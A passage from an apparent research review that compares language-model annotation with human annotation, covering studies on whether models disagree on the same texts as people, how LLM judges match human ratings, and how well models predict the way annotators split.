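*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the analogy. The study used one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labelled every text from the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

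The measure of disagreement among the models was the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

| Tasks | All three people agree | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement among people | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower agreement among people | 0.085 | 0.239 |

Models disagreed about three times as much on texts on which the three researchers disagreed. For most models, small changes to the prompt also changed the answer more often on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern among 165 crowd workers, who labelled, for each task, the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels was 0.14 higher on the texts on which the models agreed least.

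The Gini comparison is better evidence than the paper's agreement rates between models and people. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched one researcher's answer 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, but 66% of the time when they disagreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because when people are split on a text, no model can predict a particular person's answer very well, whether or not the text is difficult for the model. The Gini comparison avoids this problem because it measures the models only against each other.

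For a task on an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, although two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Vague instructions therefore seem to be one cause of both disagreement among people and variation among models. It is less clear that models would reflect disagreement that comes from values or taste, which better instructions don't remove.

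Three human votes per text are too few to tell whether the models disagree less than people do. A Gini impurity of 0.25 is roughly what 13 models produce when they split 11 to 2, which is more one-sided than the people's two-to-one split. But three people often split two to one even when the pool they are drawn from is fairly one-sided. If 80% of the pool would say yes, three people will still split almost half the time.

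*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. The options were the two opposing views and "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers.

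Part of this pattern comes from having only three answer options. When three annotators all differ, one of them must have chosen "Hard to Say", and a model that picked it may have been agreeing with that annotator. A cleaner test would use questions where the annotators split only between the two substantive views, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how the models' answers compare on those.

### Evidence that the split itself is different

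If models were interchangeable with annotators, a model and a person would agree about as often as two people do, and so would two models. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of agreement in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer on three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

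| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. A developer who measured only agreement among judges would have missed this gap. Most of the gap disappeared on task quality, which has requirements a rater can check. It was widest in a separate set of 2,430 pairwise comparisons of health answers, where agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.45 between judges and only 0.13 between judges and people.

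Averaging more judges helped, but it mostly brought the scores closer to the judges' shared opinion. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing judges and a held-out person with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, which correspond to these approximate correlations:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
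| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

They extrapolate from one to five judges and conclude that on the first two criteria no number of such judges would match even one person. For hallucinations, the projected limit is 0.43, compared with 0.44 for one person, a difference too small for an extrapolation from five judges to establish. Even matching one person would not be enough, because a stand-in for the annotator pool has to match the average of many people, which is a much more reliable guide to the pool than any single member.

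These correlations compare scores across answers, so they show whether judges and people rate the same answers highly, but not whether judges split on a particular answer in the same proportions as people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared models' splits with people's directly. They chose 2,000 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, where three to five people had labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Four models labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. A small RoBERTa model trained on the dataset served as a comparison.

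| Model | Divergence from human shares | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The divergence is Jensen–Shannon, and the correlation compares entropies, as Kohli's did. With so few votes per comment, even a perfect predictor would have a divergence well above 0 and a correlation well below 1. RoBERTa's figures are therefore a more realistic standard than these ideal values, although its lead would be exaggerated if some of the 2,000 comments were in its training data.

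Raising the temperature brought the models' shares somewhat closer to people's, especially for the two open models. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation with human entropy was 0.22 at temperature 0 and 0.21 at temperature 1. Its answers varied more at the higher temperature, but the extra variation was not concentrated on the comments people disagree about. Inoshita and colleagues say that sampling and human disagreement are distinct, and they present the samples only as an estimate of each model's probabilities.

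The models' biggest problem was choosing different labels from people, rather than varying too little. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the models' divergence from the human labels was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four models chose "disapproval" much too often and "neutral" too rarely. Rescaling the probabilities to be more or less spread out reduced the divergence by only 1% to 4%. Using human labels to correct the rate of each emotion separately reduced it by 12% to 14% for those three models, but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. The models came closest to people on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love. They did badly on approval and realisation, which readers usually have to infer from context.

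### Asking a model to predict how people will split

A developer can also ask a model directly what share of people would choose each label, instead of simulating votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, using open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. In more than 90% of 120 matched comparisons, the shares the models stated were closer to people's actual split than the shares counted from ten samples.

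That result doesn't settle whether samples can imitate annotators, because Ni and colleagues drew the samples by asking each model for the most likely human label. A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split should have given the majority label all ten times. Any variation reflected the model's uncertainty about which label would be in the majority, so it is no surprise that the samples were better at predicting the majority label and worse at predicting the split.

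Reasoning had mixed effects. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step reduced their error in about 70% of comparisons. But on items where people were closely divided, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, had lower error than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output discussed how people with different backgrounds might respond.

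None of the methods did well on closely divided items. Ni and colleagues selected these so that the minority label had between a third and a half of the votes, so always answering 50% would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, every method was wrong by 19 to 29 points on every dataset. The models often predicted a clear majority where there was none, or possibly favored the wrong label.

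Small models trained on thousands of human labels usually did better than the language models, but their good result on the chatbot preferences is misleading. They were wrong by only 9 to 11 points on the divided items, but on a random sample of the same data, their predicted variance had almost no correlation with the variance of the human votes (0.00 and 0.02). They seem to have predicted a fairly even split for everything, which gives a low error when every test item is evenly split. The language models had weak correlations on the random sample, about 0.10 to 0.18 on average, so they were slightly better at identifying which pairs were contested.

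Ni and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at predicting disagreement among people. In their data, though, larger models improved more at predicting the majority label than at predicting close splits, so general progress may not carry over fully to close splits.

### Finding contested items without measuring the split

These studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree on the same texts as people. To replace human votes, a model also has to get the size of the split right and put the majority on the correct side. Inoshita and colleagues and the 32-judge study tested the vote shares themselves and found large errors.

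The studies also conflict on how well models identify contested items. The threefold difference in Nakamura and colleagues' study is substantial, while the correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 for emotions are weak. The tasks probably explain much of this gap. Nakamura and colleagues used yes-or-no questions with written rules, and 13 models from several developers. Inoshita and colleagues used 28 categories that depend on tone and context, and examined each model's variation separately. Mukherjee and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since judges came much closer to people on the criterion with checkable requirements.

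Disagreement among models is therefore a reasonable way to choose items for people to check, at least on tasks with clear rules. How useful the flag is depends on how many items are contested. Suppose that people disagree on a fifth of 1,000 texts, and that the models disagree on 60% of those and 15% of the others. The models would flag 120 contested texts and 120 clear ones. Half the texts that reviewers checked would be contested, instead of a fifth, but 80 contested texts would go unflagged. Nakamura and colleagues' crowd experiment suggests that flags pick out texts that divide people. But it used only the texts with the most and least disagreement among models, so the flag will be less informative for those in between.

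Checking a random sample of the unflagged items too would show how many contested ones the models miss. Nakamura and colleagues build this check into a method for estimating quantities such as the share of texts that mention taxes. They count every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly mention taxes, 550 clearly do not, and 150 are ambiguous, the share is between 30% and 45%. They never take the models' split on a text as the human split, but use disagreement among models as a first estimate of which texts are ambiguous. They then correct that estimate with people's judgements on a random sample, much as Wang and Li corrected labels.

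Variation among models could also be added as an input to Lail's regression for how far to trust a judge. If it were uninformative, fitting the regression to the human votes would push its weight towards zero.

Model votes are an unsuitable target for testing whether an AI judge's confidence matches people's judgements. The judge probably shares some errors with the models that supply the votes, and the test can't detect those errors. Adding more simulated votes would make the result look more certain without revealing them.

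Whether model votes can replace human votes is less clear-cut for training. A developer could train a judge on model votes and then adjust it with a smaller number of human votes. A temperature fitted to the human votes could correct confidence that is too high overall, but it would not change verdicts the judge learned from model votes that favoured the wrong side. Correcting those verdicts would require retraining the judge on human votes for enough different items. If the aim is only to make a small judge imitate a larger one, the larger model's votes are the right target.
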